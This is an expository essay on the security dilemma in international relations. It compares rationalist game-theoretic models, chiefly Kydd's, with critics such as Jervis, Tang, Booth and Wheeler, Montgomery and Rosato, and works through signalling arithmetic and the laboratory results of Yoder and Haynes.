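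Tang and Jervis classify many cases differently. Jervis treats Japan's search for secure supplies and Britain's widening ring of territory around India as examples of what states may do for security. Tang sees expansion as a sign of malign intentions, so for him the security dilemma can cover arms buildups but not conquest. He leaves out much of the conflict that Jervis wanted to explain, and on this point he is closer to Kydd.

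Jervis's account of the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to separate offensive from defensive aims. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the American position in West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German government, which looks defensive. Whether his policy counts as offensive or defensive therefore depends on which of these goals an observer examines. Tang's test avoids the problem because it depends only on whether a state deliberately threatened others, not on why. But it needs some exception for deterrence, because peaceful states make deliberate threats to deter others all the time.

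Tang also separates the security dilemma from the spiral, a word he uses for any relationship that steadily deteriorates. A security dilemma can cause a spiral, but so can a greedy state whose neighbours arm against it. He calls the early Cold War, from about 1944 to 1948, a classic spiral, but denies that it was a security dilemma or that one caused it, because the Soviet Union under Stalin was a malign state. Tang thus sorts such cases by whether the parties meant harm. Van Evera would sort them by whether the parties made a mistake, since he keeps the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds.

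Jervis thinks Stalin's outlook and behaviour are enough to explain why the Cold War began, but he is less sure how to classify Stalin's motives. He allows that Stalin may have wanted security above all. If so, Jervis writes, it is hard to see what could have made him feel secure, short of a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and Soviet influence over much of the continent. No acceptable terms would have reassured such a Stalin. Tang would still count him as malign if he intentionally threatened others to get security.

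Tang also makes a claim one might expect from Kydd, that a genuine security dilemma generally doesn't lead states to war. This may be partly a matter of definition. In his account, as a relationship worsens, a state's preferred strategy can change from defensive to offensive while its goals stay the same. After that change, the state has malign intentions and the dilemma, strictly speaking, is over. Tang calls Franjo Tudjman, the Croatian president during the break-up of Yugoslavia, an aggressor, even though he grants that the rhetoric and behaviour of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic may have made Tudjman one.

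Tang's definition therefore identifies aggressors at the moment of aggression and leaves open whether they were harmless a few years earlier. That earlier period matters more to the question of whether peaceful groups can drive each other to war. Kydd's simplest models are limited in a different way, because in them no amount of quarrelling can turn a security seeker into a greedy actor.

### Uncertainty that never quite goes away

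Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler focus on the position of the decision-maker and divide the security dilemma into two decisions. Leaders must first judge whether another state is arming for defence or to change the status quo. They must then choose a response, which may aim to deter the other state or to reassure it. Booth and Wheeler call the uncertainty behind these decisions "unresolvable".

They give two reasons. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, since even a defensive one can help an attacker. George W. Bush's administration defended its missile shield as protection against limited attacks by countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics in Russia, China and elsewhere replied that a country with a shield might one day use it together with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike. The second reason is that nobody can fully know another person's mind. People misjudge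 even those they know best, and between governments, secrecy, deliberate deception and cultural differences make misjudgment more likely.

Booth and Wheeler cite Kydd, Glaser and others, but don't try to refute Kydd. They borrow the phrase "signal type" from this literature and write that defensively motivated states cannot signal type, though Kydd had argued that they often can. The positions differ more in wording than in substance, because Booth and Wheeler mean that a signal never convinces completely, and peace doesn't require it to.

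Some of the uncertainty they describe comes from the observer. They quote Bruce Blair and Chen Yali, who wrote in 2006 that China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts that its space technology would never have a military use. Bayes' rule gives the same result for anyone who starts with no trust, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If an analyst starts at 1 per cent, evidence a hundred times as likely to come from a security seeker as from a greedy state would raise that trust to about 50 per cent. Such strong evidence is rare, but the example suggests that worst-case analysis can prevent an observer from learning a rival's intentions, whatever the rival does.

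Booth and Wheeler accept that people can live with uncertainty, which they compare to a house with many rooms, some much safer than others. Members of the European Union can't be certain of one another's future aims, but they no longer target one another, and war between them has become unthinkable. Uncertainty therefore can't explain military competition without some other factor, such as a history of conflict, a large loss from being wrong, or leaders who can't imagine that they frighten anyone. Booth and Wheeler's remedy, which they call "security dilemma sensibility", includes the ability to see how one's own actions may have caused the other side's fear, which Acheson showed little sign of in his testimony.

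Jervis's argument in the 2001 essay is harder for Kydd to answer. He observes that hope of gain and fear of loss can lead to the same hostile act. If behaviour alone showed the motive, he argues, states would presumably recognise when they were in a security dilemma and try to cope with it. Scholars therefore have to look in the archives for what leaders privately feared. Booth and Wheeler add that historians still disagree, even with hindsight, about what past leaders wanted, so nobody should expect the leaders, with less information and little time, to have done better.

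Kydd's defenders can reply that these examples come from a biased sample. When two security seekers recognise each other, they don't have a crisis, so historians have no quarrel to explain. The cases historians still argue about are those in which the evidence was unusually poor. This is a good reply to the claim that states can never read one another's intentions, but it doesn't help a government whose own case is ambiguous. Jervis's argument is strongest there, because a government that can't see the other state's archives may reason well and still not find out what that state intends.

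### Three complaints about missing tragedy

The charge that rational models take the tragedy out of the security dilemma can mean three different things, and Kydd's side has a different answer to each. These answers are mostly reconstructions, because the critics seldom aim the charge at Kydd directly. Booth and Wheeler cite him without disputing his argument. Tang's 2010 article cites *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* in a note, but its objection to the word "rationalist", which he thinks implies that critics are irrational, is directed at James Fearon. (Tang also debated reassurance with Evan Montgomery, who questions whether a security seeker can afford a convincing signal.)

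On one reading, the charge is that security seekers fight because leaders misread one another, and a model of rational actors omits the misreading. Kydd can answer that he claimed only that conflicts usually imply greed or bias, so his theory allows the kind of conflict Jervis describes, in which bias sets two peaceful states against each other. His arms-race model also shows that rational observers can be alarmed by weapons a state built out of fear, so tragedy doesn't depend on bias.

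The answer is sound, but it narrows Kydd's claim. If bias is common, a government may find little reassurance in knowing that rational security seekers seldom fight. How useful the claim is depends on how often leaders are biased and in which direction. If they erred in both directions, undeserved trust would partly offset the effect of undeserved suspicion on the number of wars. Jervis's evidence suggests that the errors don't cancel out. British trust in Hitler came partly from the lessons of one particular war, but any government may fail to notice how threatening its own arms look, and that failure always lowers its trust in others.

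On another reading, the charge is about definition, that is, who counts as being in a security dilemma. The terms differ more than the arguments do:

| | Both sides are security seekers | One side is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tang | A security dilemma, which may cause a spiral | Possibly a spiral, but not a security dilemma |
| Kydd | A tragic spiral | A non-tragic spiral |
| Booth and Wheeler | A security paradox, if their acts make both less secure | A strategic challenge, once the other side has judged it a threat |

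Kydd concludes that most spirals are non-tragic, and Tang could express the same thought by saying that most spirals are not security dilemmas. They differ only in wording. Tang's disagreement with Booth and Wheeler is substantive, because he defines a security dilemma by the actors' actual intentions, while they define it by the actors' uncertainty about each other's intentions. For Booth and Wheeler, Britain faced a security dilemma in the mid-1930s because it was unsure what Nazi Germany wanted. By Tang's definition it did not, because Hitler meant harm. A minister in 1935 could use only Booth and Wheeler's definition, since he could not be certain of Hitler's intentions, but a historian may prefer Tang's. Kydd can say that his models include both perspectives, since the players start out unsure of each other's type and the theorist knows throughout whether the resulting conflict is tragic.

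On the third reading, a tragedy is harm that blameless people do to one another, and a theory that attributes the harm to a greedy party leaves the tragedy out. Jervis writes that international politics can be tragic in the sense that states may want mutual security but act in ways that make it harder to achieve. Mearsheimer, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, calls the situation of great powers "genuinely tragic" because nobody designed or intended it.

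But the purest cases of this kind of tragedy are in rational models. Acheson could have asked how the treaty would look from Moscow, so if he misread an innocent protest, he would be partly to blame. When two security seekers in the one-shot game attack because each trusts the other too little, neither has made a mistake, and better judgement would not have prevented the conflict. In his 2005 book, Kydd accepts that such conflicts can happen and claims only that they are the less common kind. Glaser, another rational theorist, similarly asked in GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, whether China and the United States could end up in armed conflict even if both wanted only security, and answered, "Yes, potentially."

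Kydd rejects Mearsheimer's view that tragedy is the normal condition of great powers, and Jervis gives him some support. Jervis warns that calling the Cold War a security dilemma would be "politically and psychologically attractive", since if everyone is to blame, no one is. He thinks this explanation could have been a good basis for reconciliation between Washington and Moscow if the Soviet Union had survived. Because it suits everyone, it needs stronger evidence than an explanation that one side would rather not hear.

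Jervis's own test is demanding. It requires that leaders on both sides were preoccupied with defending themselves, regretted the conflict, were open to ways of reducing it, and passed up chances to expand unless they thought expansion vital to their security. The last requirement is the hardest to apply, because leaders who believe that a state must grow or decay will see every chance to expand as vital.

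## Whether a security seeker can afford a convincing signal

A state can try to show a worried rival that it wants only security by passing up a chance to expand, which Jervis considered one mark of a peaceful government. But a greedy state can also pass up a small chance, hoping that a more trusting rival will offer it a bigger one later. Giving up something large would be more convincing, but a security seeker may not dare, because it would be weaker if the rival turned out to be greedy. Kydd argued that there is always a gesture large enough to be convincing but small enough for a security seeker to risk, though his critics think that states can seldom find it.

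### Kydd's two-round game

Kydd worked out when such gestures succeed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), and again in chapter 7 of his 2005 book. Two actors play the one-shot game twice. In the first round, every payoff is multiplied by a factor a. If a is 0.2, an actor that shows restraint and meets aggression loses 0.2 instead of 1. Each actor then sees what the other did, updates its trust and plays again at full stakes.

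The outcome to hope for is a separating equilibrium, in which security seekers show restraint in the first round and greedy actors attack, so each side learns the other's type. In the second round, two security seekers show restraint again and get 2 each, while every other pair fights and gets nothing.

This pattern is stable only if neither type would gain by acting like the other. A security seeker with trust t that shows restraint can expect a(3t − 1) from the first round, by the same calculation as in the one-shot game, and 2t from the second, since it gets 2 if the other side is also a security seeker. If it attacks, it can expect a·t from the first round and nothing from the second, because the other side now takes it for a greedy actor. Restraint is at least as good when a(3t − 1) + 2t ≥ a·t, which simplifies to a(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.

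A greedy actor that attacks at once can expect 2at from the first round and nothing afterwards. If it copies the security seekers, it can expect a(2t − 1) from the first round and then 2t from the second, when it attacks an opponent that has come to trust it. Attacking at once is at least as good when a ≥ 2t. If trust is below one half, the first round therefore separates the two types when

2t ≤ a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

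With trust at one third, a must lie between 0.67 and 2 for restraint to be a convincing signal. These limits are calculated from the payoffs in the earlier table, and different payoffs would change them. If a is 1, a security seeker can expect 0.67 from restraint and 0.33 from attack, while a greedy actor can expect 0.33 from restraint and 0.67 from attack, so only the security seeker shows restraint. If a is 0.4, a greedy actor can expect 0.53 from copying that restraint and 0.27 from attacking at once, so it copies. If a is 3, a security seeker can expect 0.67 from restraint and 1 from attack, so it attacks as a greedy actor would, and nobody learns anything.

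| Trust | Smallest first round that greedy actors won't copy | Largest first round that security seekers will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the game on people with equivalent payoffs, and their predictions agree with these limits. With trust at one third, they predict that the two types will separate when a is 0.8 or 1. When a is 0.6 or less, they expect greedy players to copy the gesture sometimes and security seekers to respond to it only sometimes. They expect everyone to attack when a is 2, which is exactly the upper limit, where a security seeker does equally well either way.

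The range exists however low trust falls. This is the basis for Kydd's claim that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", which Yoder and Haynes quote from his 2005 book. More mistrust only calls for a smaller first step. Yoder and Haynes call Mearsheimer's position incoherent as a theory of rational actors. They add that Acharya and Ramsay's model doesn't solve this problem, because the states in it can only talk, and they give up nothing by talking.

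The range narrows quickly as trust falls, though. With trust at one third, the largest workable first round is three times the smallest, but with trust at 0.1 it is only a quarter larger. A diplomat would have to know the level of trust very precisely to choose a gesture within that range. A gesture with a at 0.22 works when trust is 0.10. If trust is really 0.12, greedy actors will copy it, and if trust is really 0.08, security seekers will not dare to make it. No government measures a rival's trust to within two percentage points, and gestures come in whole units, such as a treaty, a base or a division of troops.

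A large loss from surprise attack also narrows the range. If l is 4 instead of one half and everything else stays the same, then with trust at one third, a must lie between about 0.118 and 0.133. Kydd's result still holds, but it has little practical value for a state that fears conquest.

Going more slowly makes it easier for a security seeker to send a convincing signal. If the two sides play two preliminary rounds with the same stakes before the full round, the range widens from 0.20–0.25 to 0.22–0.33 when trust is 0.1, and the upper limit disappears when trust is one third. An extra round of mutual restraint is worth twice as much to a security seeker as to a greedy actor, so a longer series of exchanges gives security seekers more reason to take the first risk. Jervis's observation that most international dealings come in small instalments therefore supports Kydd more than the two-round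 game suggests.

The claim that the range never closes also depends on what greedy actors hope to win. In his 2000 article, Kydd concludes that reassurance is possible if trustworthy actors will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. The payoffs here meet that condition because a security seeker that succeeds in the second round gets 2, and so does a greedy actor that deceives someone. If the deceiver gets 3 instead, the lower limit becomes 3t / (1 + t), and no value of a separates the types once trust is below one eighth. Greedy actors would then run the first-round risk more eagerly than security seekers would. A conqueror who expects to win an empire by lulling a rival may well fit this description, so the charge of incoherence is too strong. Kydd has shown that rational security seekers can reassure each other at any level of trust when deceit brings no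 greater prize than peace.

### Montgomery's objection

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that defensive realists such as Glaser have given an incomplete account of military reassurance. To show its motives, a security seeker must take steps that will often leave it more vulnerable. Defensive realists answer that this problem depends on whether observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence gets more for its money (the offence-defence balance). On the usual view, reassurance is easiest when observers can tell the two apart and defence has the advantage. A security seeker can then buy fortifications, which keep it safe and threaten nobody.

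Montgomery replies that these conditions make reassurance no easier. If defence has the advantage, greedy states buy defensive forces too, because they also need protection and attacking is not worthwhile. Building fortifications therefore doesn't distinguish a security seeker from a greedy state. To show its motives, a security seeker has to make large concessions, which may put it in danger.

| Military conditions | What happens when a security seeker tries to reassure |
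|---|---|
| Observers can't tell defensive forces from offensive ones | It can only cut forces that it may need for its own defence |
| Observers can tell, and attack has the advantage | Buying defensive forces is convincing but leaves it less safe for the same money |
| Observers can tell, and defence has the advantage | Buying defensive forces is safe but greedy states do it too |
| Observers can tell, and neither has the advantage | Buying defensive forces is safe, and a greedy state would have to give up its means of conquest |

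Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only under the conditions in the last row.

Montgomery illustrates the argument with three cases. In the naval race between Britain and Germany, the same battleships served for defence and attack, so either government would have made its country less safe by building fewer. Nikita Khrushchev made large cuts in the Soviet army in the 1950s while his government was building nuclear missiles. A greedy Soviet leader could have safely made the same cuts, since the missiles protected the country, and they did little to change American minds. Mikhail Gorbachev went further in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut half a million troops and withdraw tanks from Eastern Europe. These cuts reduced the Soviet army's ability to attack Western Europe, but they were also the kind of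 large concession that Montgomery thinks most security seekers would be afraid to make.

Montgomery's argument establishes that a state can rarely make a gesture that reveals its motives without endangering itself. Kydd can accept this, because his argument requires only that a dangerous gesture can still be the best choice available. In his game, a security seeker with trust at one third and a at 1 has two chances in three of being exploited in the first round. It shows restraint anyway because the remaining chance of lasting peace is worth more than what it risks.

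The last row also covers more cases than "neutral" suggests. If defensive forces cost a tenth more than offensive ones for the same safety, a rich state might gladly pay the difference to calm its neighbours. Buying only defensive forces costs more as the balance shifts towards attack and reveals less as it shifts towards defence, though it may still reveal something. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) makes this point about the case in which defence is both cheaper and easy to recognise. A security seeker then pays nothing extra to buy only defensive weapons, but all except the greediest states will do the same. Observers who see a state do this can rule out extreme greed, but not more modest designs on its neighbours.

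### Costs that honest states can't avoid

Yoder explains why states have many ways to show that they are willing to fight without sacrificing much, but few such ways to reassure each other. Theorists of signalling distinguish two ways to make a message credible. A state ties its hands when it ensures that it will suffer if it breaks its word, for instance by staking a leader's reputation on a public promise. An honest state loses nothing by this, since it means to keep the promise. A state sinks costs when it spends resources that it can't recover whatever happens later, as when it builds fortifications around land that it means to keep.

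Yoder argues that leaders who want to look resolute can usually tie their hands, because voters punish a leader who threatens and then backs down. Leaders who want to look peaceful have a harder time, because voters with hawkish views won't punish a leader for withdrawing a concession to a rival. He cites experiments that find weaker punishment for broken assurances than for broken threats, or none at all. Kydd had suggested that leaders could bind themselves by publicly embracing a pacifist ideology, but Yoder objects that this would also stop them from acting firmly against hostile third countries. Allies might punish a broken promise, but only if the state needs them and they could turn to other partners.

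The remaining option is a gesture that requires a sacrifice even from an honest state. Yoder lists the military ones that realists have proposed: cutting forces, passing up easy expansion, signing arms control agreements and avoiding offensive weapons. All of them can make a security seeker weaker, either against the rival it wants to reassure or against somebody else. A greedy state might also sign an arms control treaty that treats both sides equally, so a convincing treaty has to favour the other side. Supporting the rival's favourite international institutions also costs money, and even a state that likes those institutions would rather let others pay. In the late nineteenth century the United States kept high tariffs while Britain maintained an open trading order, and the British found it hard to tell whether the Americans opposed that order or only wanted to avoid the expense of supporting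 it.

Greedy states also suffer these losses when they copy the gesture, which changes how much the losses weaken Kydd's result. Suppose that showing restraint in the first round brings an extra fixed loss f, whoever does it and whatever the rival does. By the same arithmetic as before, a must then lie between 2t − f and (2t − f) / (1 − 2t). Both limits fall as f rises, so a smaller first round is enough. But no gesture is worth making once f is larger than 2t. With trust at 0.1, that happens when f reaches 0.2, a tenth of the value of lasting peace. A state that disarmed could easily lose that much to a threat from a third country, so a security seeker with several rivals may have no gesture worth making, even when only its relations with one of them are at issue.

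States can look outside military affairs for a signal that requires less sacrifice. Domestic reform is one possibility, since its payoff depends little on the rival. Kydd suggested that the first round could be a trade treaty and the second a security treaty. Yoder doubts that trust carries over so easily. A state can agree with its rival about trade and disagree about borders, and the rival cares most about the state's intentions on the issues that matter most to the rival. A greedy state will therefore claim that its hostile acts concern something the rival doesn't much care about. Nazi Germany told the Allies in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. China may want the islands in the South China Sea for their resources, for national pride, for military power or for control of shipping. The United States would worry about the last two motives but not much about the first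 two, so China has good reason to claim the first two.

If observers can't tell which issue lies behind an act, as this objection holds, a security seeker's arms purchase looks less alarming than it would in Kydd's model, and its trade treaty looks less reassuring. But an honest state can make its gesture on the issue its rival cares about, as Gorbachev did when he cut the tanks that worried NATO. That leads back to Montgomery's argument, because concessions are usually most dangerous on the issues a rival cares about most.

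Tang and Montgomery (2007) debated uncertainty and reassurance in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security* the summer after Montgomery's article. Tang's own work gives him reason to be more optimistic. If a genuine security dilemma generally doesn't lead to war, two peaceful states have time to make many modest gestures, and no single gesture has to settle what their motives are. The arithmetic on extra preliminary rounds also supports optimism. Montgomery's objection is stronger for states that can't wait, because a quick attack would ruin them or they expect a confrontation soon.

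Rosato goes further than Montgomery and thinks that nothing a state does is a reliable guide to its intentions. Yoder and Haynes call the objection Rosato and Montgomery share a "Goldilocks problem", in which gestures are either too dangerous to make or carry too little risk to convince. Rosato's 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, applies his view to cases that others had described as examples of mutual trust, including Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time, Britain and the United States around 1900, and the two superpowers between 1985 and 1990. He argues that each side remained acutely uncertain about the other's intentions and so competed for security.

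Kydd can accept that states remain unsure of each other, because restraint requires only enough trust to pass a threshold. None of these pairs went to war with each other in the years Rosato lists. This is consistent with his claim, which is about competition, since a state can be very unsure of a rival and still prefer an arms build-up to an attack. But if these relationships were rivalries without war even on the most suspicious reading, gestures that fell short of full proof may have been enough to prevent war.

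### When one side is growing stronger

In Kydd's game, neither side gains power between the two rounds. Offensive realists, the structural realists who follow Mearsheimer, argue that a rising state is a harder case, and Yoder and Haynes agree. A greedy state that is still weak has to behave well because stronger states would punish it otherwise, and it is willing to wait because it knows that good behaviour will let it grow.

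Suppose trust is 0.4. Then a greedy state will attack in the first round only if a is at least 0.8. If the state expects its power to double, what it could seize today is worth about half of what it could seize later, so a is roughly 0.5. It therefore does better by imitating a security seeker. A rising security seeker gives up nothing by being patient, so its patience doesn't convince other states that it isn't greedy.

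Yoder uses China as his example. In the early 2000s China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that a China with hostile aims would have behaved the same way, since cooperation kept its economy growing and delayed any attempt to contain it. The United States hedged by competing with China in ways short of war, as formal models of shifting power predict. Two states that might both have been security seekers drifted into rivalry because China could make no gesture that a greedy state in its position wouldn't also have made.

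Yoder reports two partial remedies, both available to the declining state. It can oppose the rising state a little whatever that state does, which reduces what a greedy state gains in the game's second round by deceit in the first. Or it can withdraw from a region, which makes a greedy state more tempted to expand there in the first round because nobody would punish it. Either remedy makes it less attractive for a greedy state to imitate a security seeker, but the declining state loses something by either one, even when the rising state is honest.

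Haynes and Yoder (2020), in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, found that states can behave more honestly when they are unsure of a different thing, namely what their rivals will regard as cooperative. A greedy state that is unsure may make a sacrifice and get no credit for it, so it has more reason to pursue what it really wants. Their historical example is the split between China and the Soviet Union. The same uncertainty must also discourage honest states to some extent, since they can't be sure of getting credit either. Together, these studies support a weaker version of Kydd's claim. Rising states can send partly credible signals under some conditions, but a single round fully reveals states' motives only if the balance of power stays constant.

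### People playing Kydd's game

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people do what rational actors could do in theory. They ran the two-round game with 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Each time, the computer paired two subjects at random and gave each of them the payoffs of a security seeker or of a greedy actor. In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 if both sides showed restraint, 67 cents for attacking someone who showed restraint, 33 cents if both attacked and nothing if only the other side attacked. A greedy actor earned 67 cents if both showed restraint and $1 for attacking someone who showed restraint, and the other two payoffs were the same.

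Subjects knew their own type and the probability that the other player was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round payoffs were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times those of the second round. After the first round, each subject saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent reward and reported their confidence in the guess before playing the second round. Subjects couldn't talk to each other.

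Yoder and Haynes made conditions easy for Kydd's theory, reasoning that a theory that fails under the best circumstances is unlikely to do well elsewhere. Their early trials, with trust at one third only, had produced far less cooperation than the model implies, so they added two higher levels of trust. If everyone had played as the model implies, pairs of security seekers would always have ended with mutual restraint in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

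The pattern Kydd described appeared. Security seekers were about equally willing to show restraint in the first round at the three lowest stakes, and became less willing as the stakes rose further. Greedy players' willingness fell much sooner, with a sharp drop between stakes of 0.2 and 0.4. As a result, security seekers sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Subjects' trust also rose more after a gesture made at higher stakes. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end in mutual restraint at medium stakes, when gestures were fairly common and fairly credible.

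But they did not reach it very often. When Yoder and Haynes pooled all three levels of trust, the share of pairs that did peaked at just over 40 per cent, at stakes of 0.6. With trust at two thirds, it peaked at 54 per cent, at stakes of 1. With trust at one third, between 60 and 80 per cent of the pairs of security seekers ended in conflict at stakes from 0.4 to 1. Conflict here means that at least one of the pair attacked in the second round.

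Rational players would produce some of that conflict. With trust at one third, stakes of 0.4 and 0.6 are too low to separate the types, so greedy players should sometimes copy the gesture and security seekers should sometimes disregard it. The model fails at stakes of 0.8 and 1, where two rational security seekers should always have recognised each other. Yoder and Haynes also found that low trust made reassurance harder, and they count this against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust doesn't matter. They acknowledge in a note, however, that in his own model the range of stakes that separates the types shrinks as trust falls. In practice, stakes will often fall outside a narrow range, and the experiment confirms this weakness of the model at least as much as it contradicts the model.

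### Cautious players and rational ones

Irrationality may not fully explain the gap between model and laboratory, because a rational security seeker should also take other people's caution into account. In the one-shot game, restraint is the better choice if the other side shows restraint at least half the time. If there is a two-thirds chance that the other side is a security seeker, this condition is met when every security seeker shows restraint. If only seven in ten of them do, the chance of meeting restraint falls to 47 per cent, and a rational security seeker should attack. Pessimism among some security seekers can therefore make attack rational for the rest. This reason for a rational actor to fight another security seeker has nothing to do with greed, and Kydd's models leave it out because everyone in them reasons equally well.

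Yoder and Haynes checked whether this explains their results. They calculated the best choice for a security seeker given how the other subjects had behaved, including their excessive caution. Restraint was still the better choice in many situations. With trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, for instance, a subject could expect to earn 91 cents by showing restraint in the first round and 65 cents by attacking. Subjects attacked 43.4 per cent of the time in situations where rational security seekers should have shown restraint, so a response to other people's excessive caution can't account for all the attacks.

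Another rational explanation is harder to rule out. As in the one-shot game, everyone attacking is an equilibrium at every level of trust, and subjects who attacked may have been playing it. Kydd set it aside, arguing that players who trust each other enough would choose a better equilibrium when one is available, and Yoder and Haynes follow him. Some subjects may also have disliked risk, in which case the dollar payoffs understate how much they minded being exploited.

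The subjects' stated beliefs count against both explanations. Yoder and Haynes compared security seekers who attacked in the first round, when restraint would have been wiser, with those who showed restraint. After seeing the other player cooperate, the attackers raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, and the others raised theirs by 25. The attackers guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the others. Someone who merely dislikes risk, or expects widespread fighting, has no reason to misjudge what a cooperative move means. The attackers seem to have been too pessimistic, and they didn't improve over the 24 to 43 games in a session.

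Yoder and Haynes conclude that structural realist pessimism is wrong about what anarchy requires of rational states but partly right about how some people behave. They attribute worst-case thinking to the individual, since other subjects in the same situation took the risk. This fits Kydd's theory fairly well, because many of the conflicts between security seekers in the laboratory involved a player with a biased view of the other side. It fits his optimism about actual governments much less well. If about half of all pairs of security seekers fail to reassure each other when trust is at two thirds, the stakes are carefully chosen and no gestures are misread, leaders with less trust and worse information can hardly expect to do better.

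Some differences between leaders and undergraduates make reassurance easier, and others make it harder. Governments have advisers and time, they can talk to each other, and they can arrange more than one preliminary round. Yoder and Haynes grant that policymakers may reason more carefully than their subjects and so behave more as the model predicts, although many of the subjects were majors in a highly ranked economics programme. But nobody in the laboratory could lose more than a dollar or two in a game. A government that fears a disarming first strike needs much more trust than the subjects did before it will show restraint, and the range of gestures it can safely make is far narrower than any the subjects had to find.

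## How often honest misreadings cause conflict between security seekers

In the laboratory version of Kydd's game, every subject saw exactly what the other player had done. Governments have to work from intercepted messages, satellite photographs and diplomats' impressions, some of which are misleading, so even an unbiased observer who reasons correctly will sometimes mistake a security seeker for a greedy actor. Kydd's claim that security seekers seldom fight depends on how many conflicts these honest misreadings cause, as distinct from the biased ones that Jervis described.

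### Kydd's model of noisy readings

Kydd had already used error-prone readings in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, and he gave them their fullest treatment in "The Spiral of Fear", the third chapter of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Before two states play the one-shot game, each gets a reading of the other's type. The reading may be wrong, and neither state knows what reading the other has received. A security seeker therefore has to worry that the other state is greedy, and also that the other state is a security seeker that has misread it and is about to attack out of fear.

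With the payoffs from the one-shot game, restraint is the better choice when the chance of meeting restraint is at least one half. Suppose that 80 per cent of actors are security seekers, the rest are greedy, and readings are right nine times in ten for both types. Out of 1,000 possible opponents, 800 are security seekers and 200 are greedy. Reassuring readings come from 720 security seekers and 20 greedy actors, so trust after a reassuring reading is 720 out of 740, or 97 per cent. Alarming readings come from 80 security seekers and 180 greedy actors, so trust after an alarming reading is 80 out of 260, or 31 per cent.

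A security seeker that gets an alarming reading of its opponent will attack, because the chance that the opponent is peaceful is then only 31 per cent, too low to justify restraint. After a reassuring reading that chance is 97 per cent, but a peaceful opponent still has a one in ten chance of misreading the security seeker and attacking. The chance of meeting restraint is therefore 97 per cent times 0.9, or about 88 per cent, which is high enough for the security seeker to hold back.

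Suppose 10,000 pairs of actors meet, and a conflict occurs whenever at least one side attacks. In 6,400 pairs, both actors are security seekers. They keep the peace only if both read each other correctly, which happens 81 per cent of the time, so 1,216 of these pairs fight. The other 3,600 pairs include a greedy actor, and all of them fight. Of the 4,816 conflicts in total, 1,216, or 25 per cent, are tragic. If readings are right 99 times in 100, only 127 pairs of security seekers fight, and the tragic share drops to 3 per cent.

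Kydd reached the same conclusion in general terms, stating that tragic spirals are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves" (quoted in Acemoglu and Wolitzky). The example supports his claim, although one conflict in four is not a very small proportion.

Honest misreadings can stop causing conflict between security seekers when security seekers make up a larger share of actors. Suppose that 95 per cent of actors are security seekers and that readings are again right nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 opponents, 95 security seekers and 45 greedy actors give alarming readings. Trust after an alarming reading is 95 out of 140, or 68 per cent, so a security seeker still shows restraint. There are 975 conflicts among the 10,000 pairs, and all of them involve a greedy actor.

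But if readings improve to 96 per cent accuracy, 38 security seekers and 48 greedy actors produce alarming readings. Trust falls to 44 per cent, and security seekers start to act on alarms they used to ignore. Conflicts rise to about 1,680, and 42 per cent of them are tragic.

| Accuracy of readings | Tragic share if 80% are security seekers | Tragic share if 95% are security seekers |
|---|---|---|
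| 90% | 25% | 0% |
| 96% | 12% | 42% |
| 99% | 3% | 16% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, better information makes outcomes worse before it improves them. If mutual restraint is worth 1, security seekers earn 0.93 on average when they ignore 90 per cent accurate readings, and 0.87 when they act on 96 per cent accurate ones. It is rational for each of them to act on the more accurate readings, but they would all do better without them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a similar effect in their own model, calling it "so-so signals are worst" and crediting the idea to James Fearon. Kydd's claim about what happens "as information improves" is therefore reliable when information is already very good, but less so in a peaceful world where intelligence agencies have just become good enough for governments to believe them.

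In Kydd's model, fear of a catastrophic surprise attack can also make tragic conflict more common. When l, the loss from being attacked while showing restraint, rises from one half to 4, a security seeker needs an 89 per cent chance of meeting restraint before it will show restraint itself. With 80 per cent security seekers and 90 per cent accuracy, that chance was only 88 per cent after a reassuring reading. A state almost sure of its opponent's good intentions will therefore attack, because it can't be sure enough that the opponent has read it correctly. Everyone fights, and 64 per cent of the conflicts are tragic. With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of meeting restraint after a reassuring reading rises to nearly 99 per cent, and the tragic share falls back to 3 per cent even though l is still 4.

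Governments can reduce errors by collecting more information. If each state in the first example had three independent readings instead of one and went by the majority, the error rate would fall from 10 per cent to about 3, and the tragic share from 25 per cent to 9.

### What an outsider should conclude from a conflict

Kydd also argues that trustworthy states may enter conflict, but that an outsider, such as a historian or a third government, who sees two states fight should become more convinced that they are not trustworthy. In the example with 80 per cent security seekers and 90 per cent accuracy, the chance that at least one of two states is greedy is 36 per cent before the outsider knows whether they fight, and 75 per cent after the outsider learns that they do.

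Seeing the conflict should raise the outsider's estimate of the chance that a particular state is greedy only from 20 to 42 per cent, so that state is still more likely than not to want only security. At least one of the two states is probably greedy, but the outsider can't tell which from the conflict alone.

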